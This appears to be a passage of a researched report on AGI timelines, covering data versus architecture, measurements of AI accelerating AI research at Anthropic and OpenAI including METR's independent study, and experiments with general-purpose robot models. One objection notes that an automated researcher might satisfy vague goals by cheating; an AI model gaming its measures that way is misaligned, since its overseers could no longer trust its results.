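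Money also buys data. Companies that supply expert examples and practice environments earn billions of dollars a year, and Patel expects their revenue to reach tens of billions soon. He suspects that data already explain most of the progress, because companies with open models trail the leaders by only about four months. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but can't copy its architecture that way. The gap could also be short for other reasons, such as researchers changing employers.

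A study he organised, described in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), supports the suspicion more directly. It compared public datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better datasets accounted for more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the gains in data came from improved methods of filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers develop without expert knowledge of other fields. So "data" and "research" are less separate than the debate suggests, and both respond to spending. The study covered only pretraining, with a computing budget of at most about $100,000, so it may not describe what happens at the largest scale.

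In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel accepts that present models lack something important but argues that they may find it for us. This argument changed his forecast. In December 2025 he had thought it absurd that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for learning, when people had failed for decades.

He now answers that AI solved a famous mathematical problem without being able to ask deep questions. He adds that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding while an AI company only needs a method that works. Much of the progress in machine learning came from trying and combining known ideas. He cites Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, two years earlier because the main pieces already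 existed.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that this leaves out most of the work, which is turning vague goals into measures that an automated researcher cannot satisfy by cheating. Someone would have to define such a measure for general intelligence. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as a model's error on text it has not seen and the time it takes to master an unfamiliar video game. But a model can predict text very well and still not learn on the job. The video game measure is closer to what the sceptics want, though the ARC results show how quickly developers can adapt to a particular kind of game.

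On this argument, AGI could arrive by 2030 even if LeCun is right that language models will never be AGI, because they could help to find its design. The sceptics' view that language models lack an ability AGI needs supports a late date only if that ability is hard to find even with the help of present AI.

AI might also change the world a great deal while it still lacks some ability. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's scale. The average expert gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture, and another 35% chance that it would be about as important as electricity. The same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The importance and AGI figures are different kinds of average, so they are only roughly comparable, but many panellists apparently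 expect that whatever delays AGI will delay AI's effects less.

### Observations that would count for each side

In the interview covered by 鉅亨網, LeCun predicted that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone, even if nobody had found one yet. About half of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll already thought that AGI needs a breakthrough, but there is no sign of a consensus. LeCun's prediction would prove right if the leading companies shifted most of their training to world models, and wrong if they kept their present designs and continued to improve on work outside mathematics and code.

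The most informative test of continual learning would be to give an agent six months of work in an ordinary office, with notes and a long memory but no retraining by its developer, and measure how often it makes mistakes on the firm's own tasks. If its error rate fell as fast as a new employee's, Amodei would have good reason to say that changes to the weights are unnecessary. Patel's diagnosis would stand if the agent made the same mistakes in the sixth month as in the first. His example is that GPT-6 can solve prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

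Patel asks what would happen if companies spent a trillion dollars, instead of billions, on practice environments for reinforcement learning. The results would offer another test. Sceptics would expect models to improve a lot at the skills they had practised and only a little at everything else. If models improved just as much at skills that had no environment, such as negotiating or managing staff, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view.

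Some striking results would settle less about the pace of AI than they seem to. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports predictions by Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that within the next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at both would be awkward for LeCun, who says that no robot can yet do what a cat can, but would be consistent with Erdil's forecast for 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, expects superintelligence in 2027, so another year of impressive but patchy progress would count against him.

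## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The shortest forecasts assume that AI will do a growing share of the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose AGI is eight years away at the pace of 2025. If AI's help doubles that pace once, AGI takes four years. If the pace is instead twice as fast in the first year, four times as fast in the second and eight times as fast in the third, AGI takes two years and three months. Forecasters who agree on how much work is left can therefore give very different dates.

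AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI helps their research, and METR has made its own inside Anthropic. Most show that AI is speeding up research, but they are much less clear about how large the effect is and whether it will keep growing.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

A speed-up can fade because ideas get harder to find. Each year, AI companies have made their algorithms about three times as efficient, but they have also roughly tripled their research staff and their chips for experiments. Without those increases, progress would probably have slowed.

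Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's help would outweigh this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any additional people or chips. In slightly simplified form, their condition is

r × c × u > 1

where r is the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that come from doubling research effort, c is the number of points that a doubling in efficiency adds to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and u is the number of doublings in research effort that each extra point brings. If the product is above 1, each doubling in efficiency leads to more than one further doubling. If it is below 1, every round of improvement is smaller than the last.

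Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have grown at similar rates. Their data on models and computing power imply that c is about 4.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself only if each ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is equivalent to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the threshold.

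But a loop that does not sustain itself can still have a large effect. At 9% per point the product is about 0.56. One doubling in efficiency then leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, and so on, which adds up to

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 doublings.

AI's help could therefore more than double what human researchers achieve without causing an intelligence explosion, so evidence that a company is progressing twice as fast does not show that one has begun.

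The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research output really doubled while models gained fewer than five points, the loop is already above the threshold. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and few people can accurately judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

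Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead quickly to AGI. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a fairly narrow skill whose results are often easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in such skills could accelerate while others, such as judgement in an ordinary job, improve more slowly. They also accept that a narrow system might discover something that closes this gap, such as a way for models to learn after deployment.

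### Faster parts and a slower whole

A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of research ten times faster and does nothing for the other 20%. A project that used to take one year now takes 0.2 + 0.08 years, so the whole runs

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times faster.

If AI did the 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. By the same formula, AI that makes 55% of the work 12 times faster doubles the overall pace.

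AI's help with research at OpenAI varies widely by task. Without human help, the company's agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs in October 2026, 35% of assignments to launch a run, and 25% of assignments involving code that runs finished models, according to OpenAI data reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

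The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become faster. Some of a twelvefold gain may consist of charts, checks and side experiments that nobody would have done before, because they are worth less than the time they would have taken.

OpenAI partly avoided this problem by asking 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its output by about 1.7, assuming that output is proportional to headcount. People may answer such hypothetical questions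 badly too, but the result is much closer to a doubling than to a twelvefold increase.

Output counts and staff surveys are also flawed measures of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

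### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's newer study starts from the models' test scores, which measure the results of research rather than the effort. The visit to Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took roughly as much work as two or three full-time researchers could do in that time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

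Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which includes its unreleased models. METR compared the rise in these scores since October 2025 with the rise over the previous 19 months.

| Comparison | New pace ÷ old pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main calculation | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
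| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 | 1.3–3 |
| OpenAI's models, compared with Epoch AI's trend | About 1.2 | – |

The last row uses figures from OpenAI's own report, as cited by iXBT. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole industry and the two periods overlap.

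The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is a reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The starting period could also have been unusually slow. The index consists of tasks that are easy to score, so progress on messier work may not have doubled. METR also mentions an error in the other direction, since automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

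METR is more confident in ruling out bigger training runs as the cause of the faster pace, because the growth of training compute did not accelerate. Earlier in 2026, bigger training runs had been a serious alternative explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up, partly because Claude Mythos's abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

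METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It says this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. With training compute ruled out, several other causes remain possible, including better training data and good ideas that people had without AI's help.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement inside METR too, although the group as a whole believed that the pace had doubled. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

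### Anthropic's lower estimates before November

Before November, Anthropic had not publicly claimed that AI had doubled the speed of research. Its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7.

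These figures conflict with METR's less than the headlines suggest, because all of them are compatible with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 on the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these models finished training between July and October, so Anthropic could not have had complete results for all of them in September.

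The numbers also measure different things. METR's doubling is the change in the overall pace, whatever its cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional pace, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. So on METR's own figures, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still correctly describe AI's contribution in October.

Anthropic's wording in August was nevertheless more confident than its private analysis. According to Brinsa, the version of the risk report that METR was allowed to read gave a central estimate of a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

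The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has since crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

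### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also estimates what share of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. Reuters reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a systematic error in their ratings would affect the whole index.

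Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend on how Claude's share of the work grows. If the share grows by another 25 percentage points every six months, Claude leads half the work by February 2027 and all of it by early 2028. If instead the ratio of work Claude leads to work it doesn't keeps growing at the rate of those six months, Claude leads half by October 2026. Researchers have probably handed over the easiest work first, so the rest may take longer than either calculation suggests.

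AI that leads a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress. According to METR, AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

OpenAI's best-known milestone is easier to reach than its name implies. In September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

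OpenAI's November report shows that agents' success rates have risen since the spring, doubling for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI could not determine how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from changes in the tasks researchers gave them. An agent left alone still fails most tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Use of the agents is growing even faster than their success rates. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day in October, 11 times as many as in May, and the median researcher's use would have cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

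In a much smaller test run outside the companies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and both companies have built better models since. But the results fit OpenAI staff's description of agents that can carry out research but are much weaker at judging whether it is any good.

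### What could hold research back

Forecasters disagree most about the part of research that AI does not speed up. If that part stays at a fifth, research as a whole can speed up at most fivefold, but the limit rises if AI gradually takes over that part too.

Much of that fifth might be spent waiting for training runs to finish. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, including a two-month final run. Making everything except that run ten times faster cuts the total to 2.4 months, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Companies can start several runs at once, and better software can shorten each run, so waiting limits the pace less than this example suggests.

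The supply of chips for experiments may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and running the AI researchers would itself use some of those chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

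How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the number of experiments stayed the same while the amount of thinking grew a hundredfold. Progress would grow tenfold if it were the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, but it wouldn't grow at all if every idea needed a fixed number of experiments. Economists have tried to estimate which case is closer to reality, but their results are inconclusive.

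Small experiments can't always replace large ones either. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many improvements therefore show their full value only in expensive runs. This may be a permanent feature of the technology, or it may reflect the kinds of improvements researchers looked for while their budgets were growing.

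Judgement is another possible limit. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must check closely before using it at scale. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Infobae quotes another researcher who had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

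Anthropic got a result more favourable to AI when it compared the choices its researchers had made at decision points in their projects with the choices Claude would make. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Both companies' findings could be right, because choosing the next step in a project that somebody else has defined is easier than choosing the project.

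In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam bases his case against the forecasters' curves on OpenAI's data, and he reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. The November figures weaken that reading but not his point about 80% reliability. His objection to benchmarks also applies to METR's doubling, which is a doubling in test scores.

Those who expect faster progress reply that METR looked for such limits and found no significant ones in algorithms, chips or data for the next 12 months. This is the best-informed assessment of the question, but METR says its understanding changed several times during the study and that it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

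Progress might instead come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses chips at 50% of their theoretical efficiency. AI can double that figure, perhaps very quickly, but it can't go above 100%. Or suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI made one of them free, training would cost half as much, and further savings would have to come from the other. A year of doubled pace could be one of these bursts or the start of a longer speedup, and we can't tell which from one company's test scores over 12 months.

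### Responses to METR's report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that even people who had seen all of this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

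Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has since changed its rules to require withdrawal in such cases. METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. But METR itself disclosed the job offer, and it published a finding less flattering than Anthropic's own August statement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to appear to be progressing quickly, though its chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time.

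People's opinions of the report mostly followed what they already believed. A sceptic of intelligence explosions said it "is missing too much". Cotra, at the other extreme, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more concrete evidence. *AI 2027* moved its dates years earlier, while Zvi changed his only slightly.

The sceptics' best evidence came two weeks later in the report on OpenAI, which contained more public data than METR's and showed a much smaller change of pace, though OpenAI's researchers use AI just as heavily. If AI's help were the main cause of Anthropic's doubling, a similar effect should appear at OpenAI. The effect may be delayed there because the company paused some of its training in the summer and autumn, or Anthropic may have found improvements that have little to do with AI's help. The redacted evidence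 might show which explanation is right. Without it, forecasters have one estimate that the pace increased by a factor of about 2 and another of about 1.2. The shortest forecasts are plausible only if the pace matches the higher figure and keeps rising.

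## Experiments with robots that learn many tasks

AI speeds up AI research partly because a computer can repeat an experiment thousands of times, but a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to practise in real time with real plates. General robotic labour may therefore arrive well after machines can do most intellectual work. Since 2025, researchers have produced better evidence on this than demonstration videos by testing single models that control several kinds of robot and carry out many tasks.

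### Why physical skill may lag

Moravec's paradox is that many tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy to automate, while tasks a small child can do, such as picking up a toy from a cluttered floor, are not. Hans Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills that feel effortless may be the more complicated ones. Differences between people fit this idea. A grandmaster nearly always beats an average club player, but almost every healthy adult can pour a glass of water, which suggests that evolution has already brought that skill close to its limit.

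But the argument doesn't imply a date. Eyesight also took a very long time to evolve, yet software became good at labelling photographs within a few years of researchers finding the right method. Forecasters who expect a long delay therefore need more specific reasons.

Handling objects depends on small forces at the points of contact. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

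People manage this largely by touch. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment from Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, but eventually lit the match. A robot that slow might still be worth having if it worked all night, but the woman could still feel with the rest of her fingers and sense the forces in her muscles.

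Another reason for delay is that a robot's mistakes can hurt people. *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots* (Edwards, 2025) reports Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall as another of the same build weighs eight times as much, so a small humanoid falling harmlessly is weak evidence that a large one would be safe.

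Robots also have nothing like the web to learn from. People wrote trillions of words for their own purposes, and AI companies could later train on them. Nobody has kept a similar record of the joint movements and forces people use in housework.

### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The start-up Physical Intelligence has built several, and *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail.

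Training starts from a model that has already learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each moment in a recording consists of the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "put away the dishes", and the movements that followed. The training program adjusts the model to make those movements more probable, given the images and the instruction. In the first stage of π0.5's training, the team encoded movements as tokens, so the model could learn from robot recordings, picture captions and text in the same way.

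Producing tokens one after another is too slow to control an arm. A second stage therefore adds a smaller network, the "action expert", which starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps to form a smooth movement.

When the robot runs, the model first converts a broad command into a short subtask. Told to clean the bedroom, it might output "pick up the pillow". It then chooses a movement using the images and the subtask:

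P(subtask, movement | images, command) = P(subtask | images, command) × P(movement | images, subtask)

This split lets the two halves learn from different data. Web pictures and spoken instructions help with choosing the subtask, while recordings from other robots help with the movement.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these models, which plans 50 small movements at a time. Most of its robots make 50 movements a second, so a plan covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new plan based on fresh images, so it can correct itself two or three times a second. These models have no sense of touch and work from camera images and the positions of the joints and grippers.

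### Where the movement data come from

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation (a person steers the robot remotely) | Exact movements matched to images | Slow, skilled work with little feedback about force | About 1 year in the largest reported dataset, by mid-2025 |
| Simulation | Cheap and plentiful | Inaccurate friction and contact | Limited mainly by computing power |
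| Video of people | Enormous variety | No motor commands or forces | About 35,000 years on YouTube |
| Robots' own practice or work | Includes the robot's own mistakes | The robot must already be fairly competent | 22 years at one parcel-sorting company |

The amounts come from Goldberg, whose figure for teleoperation either soon went out of date or left out privately held data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π∗0.6* that Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, or about two to ten years' worth.

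Simulation works well for training robots to fly, walk and do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because friction depends on tiny surface irregularities that nobody can measure accurately. A robot can therefore master a task in simulation and still fail at it with real objects.

The companies disagree most about video. According to Brooks, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla are relying on recordings of people doing everyday tasks, in Tesla's case from cameras on workers' helmets and backpacks. Goldberg doubts that software can recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Physical Intelligence combines video with many other kinds of data, so its results can't show whether video alone would be enough.

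Its experiments do show that mixing sources of training data helps. Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots doing chores, made in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and the web. Without the recordings from other robots, the wheeled robots did significantly worse. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to ordinary chores but hurt performance with unfamiliar kinds of object.

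### Chores in homes the model had never seen

Most people know these robots from promotional videos, which are weak evidence of what the robots can do because a company can film many attempts, show the best one, and arrange the room to suit the robot. In a controlled trial, researchers fix the task and the scoring rule in advance and count the failures. Brooks complains that videos of human-like robot hands usually show one task, and that the skill hardly carries over to any other.

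Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of these jobs took two to five minutes and involved several objects. The team reported that the robots succeeded consistently when given one general command.

The score was the share of steps a robot completed, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50%. That is a sensible way to compare models, but a householder might see half-cleared dishes as a failure. Each average also came from only ten trials. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 94%.

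A second experiment, in mock homes, is more informative about how such robots might improve. The team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations while holding the number of training examples constant. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. On these chores, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well in the test homes, which were new to it, as a version trained in those homes.

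Another result fits Moravec's paradox. The robot did slightly better when π0.5 chose its subtasks than when a human expert told it what to do next. Deciding what to do was apparently not the main difficulty in these rooms, though the expert may have been worse than the model at picking commands that suited it.

The failures were mostly physical. The robot struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, and its arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the spill that it was supposed to wipe. In some trials it opened and closed the same drawer several times. The control system also had no separate software for detecting collisions, which would matter more around young children than in a supervised trial.

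### Learning from practice

A robot that only copies demonstrations can't be expected to do better than the people who gave them, and its small errors add up. Amin and colleagues therefore let robots practise while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

A label at the end of a five-minute attempt doesn't show which movements helped. To find out, the team trained a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later predicts 80. The robot has advanced by 20 steps' worth in only ten, so those movements were better than expected by

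100 − 80 − 10 = 10 steps.

The training program labels movements as positive if this number is above a threshold and negative otherwise, and labels all human corrections as positive. The main model then trains on both positive and negative movements, with their labels. When the robot is working, the software always prompts the model for "positive" movements, so the model can learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

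The tests covered making a double espresso within 200 seconds, folding assorted laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut the failure rate by more than half. One round of practice often produced a large gain.

In the team's longer runs, one robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs demonstrate endurance, but the comparisons before and after practice are better evidence that the method works.

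The time limits give some idea of how far robots still are from matching people. In the harder laundry task, the robot was tested on a button-up shirt and had up to 500 seconds to fold it. A slow robot can still be useful, but it has to be much cheaper per hour than the person it replaces. Each task in these experiments also needed its own round of practice, and general robotic labour would involve many thousands of tasks.

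### One model for many tasks

π0.7, published in April 2026, brought these separately trained skills into one model. Ai and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, human video, web data and the recorded attempts of earlier models, including bad ones. They labelled attempts by speed and quality and marked the mistakes, then asked the finished model for fast, high-quality, error-free work. Without training for any single task, it roughly matched the specialised models at making espresso, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did.

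When the team trained models on progressively larger but lower-quality sets of laundry recordings, the models with labels kept improving, while those without labels could get worse.

In the most impressive test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with heavy industrial arms, for which the company had no folding data. Nearly all of its folding data came from a pair of lighter arms, which need a different grip. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who also knew the light arms but had never folded a shirt with the heavy ones, succeeded in 80.6%.

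The result shows that a skill learned on one robot can transfer to another, so a company can collect data on cheap arms and use the skill on expensive ones. This makes every hour of recording more valuable. The result does not show that the robot folds as well as a person, because the operators were working through remote controls and would hardly ever have failed with their own hands.

New tasks were harder for the model. It could do some short ones immediately, such as wiping headphones or scooping rice into a cooker, but it could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, because that took several stages and up to five minutes. It succeeded when a person gave it instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, and the robot did about as well without the person. This training required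 no new recordings of movements, so people may soon be able to teach robots some tasks by telling them what to do, much as they would train a new colleague, instead of programming them.

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At those rates, a household robot that did 20 chores a day would fail at up to two if all were familiar, and at four to eight if all were new. Someone would have to notice and fix each failure, which could take longer than doing the chore.

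It is also hard to tell which tasks are really new. Physical Intelligence admits that its dataset is too large to rule out similar tasks, and air fryers or appliances like them did appear in human video and outside datasets. The company also chose the tasks and ran the trials in all three papers, so outsiders need to confirm its results using their own rooms and objects.

### Is touch necessary?

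Brooks objects to the kind of data rather than the amount. People who expect robots to learn dexterity from very large datasets usually point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning beat decades of engineering. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first had to put the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits it into frequency bands. These methods grew out of the work of telephone engineers, who had established what a listener needs to hear.

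Engineers have never had a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to somebody else. In Brooks's view, the data a robot gets from video therefore lacks the essential part. He also thinks researchers are teaching robots the wrong thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas most robots learn a direct link from sensor readings to action.

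He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls the idea that humanoids will be able to take over people's manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) still reported this as his view in February, two months before the π0.7 results.

Those results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, but laundry is not the best example. Brooks quotes the robot engineer Benjie Holson, who explains that towels and T-shirts suit today's robots unusually well. A pinch is enough to hold them, the camera image shows whether the grip is good, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Making espresso is more demanding, because the robot has to press down the coffee and lock a metal holder firmly into the machine. π0.7 also peeled vegetables, sliced a courgette and made a peanut butter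 sandwich, all without touch sensors. Its separate step for choosing subtasks is at least a simple form of the planning Brooks says is missing.

These robots had two-fingered grippers on arms fixed to a table or a wheeled base, so they hardly test Brooks's claims about humanoids. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will not look much like people. General robotic labour doesn't require a human shape, but the robots must be able to do nearly every physical job, including ones that depend on touch. A nurse inserting a cannula, for example, presses on the skin to find the vein, and kitchen trials can't show that a robot could do this with cameras alone.

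Researchers are trying to record touch as well. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a robot hand with touch sensors sits about ten centimetres from a person's hand and copies its movements. The person feels some of the resistance at the joints, while the sensors record the contact. If devices like this became cheap and common, his objection would be much weaker.

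### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg agrees with fast forecasters that large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but disagrees about when. The Robot Report contrasts his view with the views of Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who expect humanoids to perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years.

Goldberg's argument starts from an estimate by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. A calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take about 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, collected in less than a year. At that rate, he says, robots would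 need 100,000 years to catch up. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview from January, repeats the argument.

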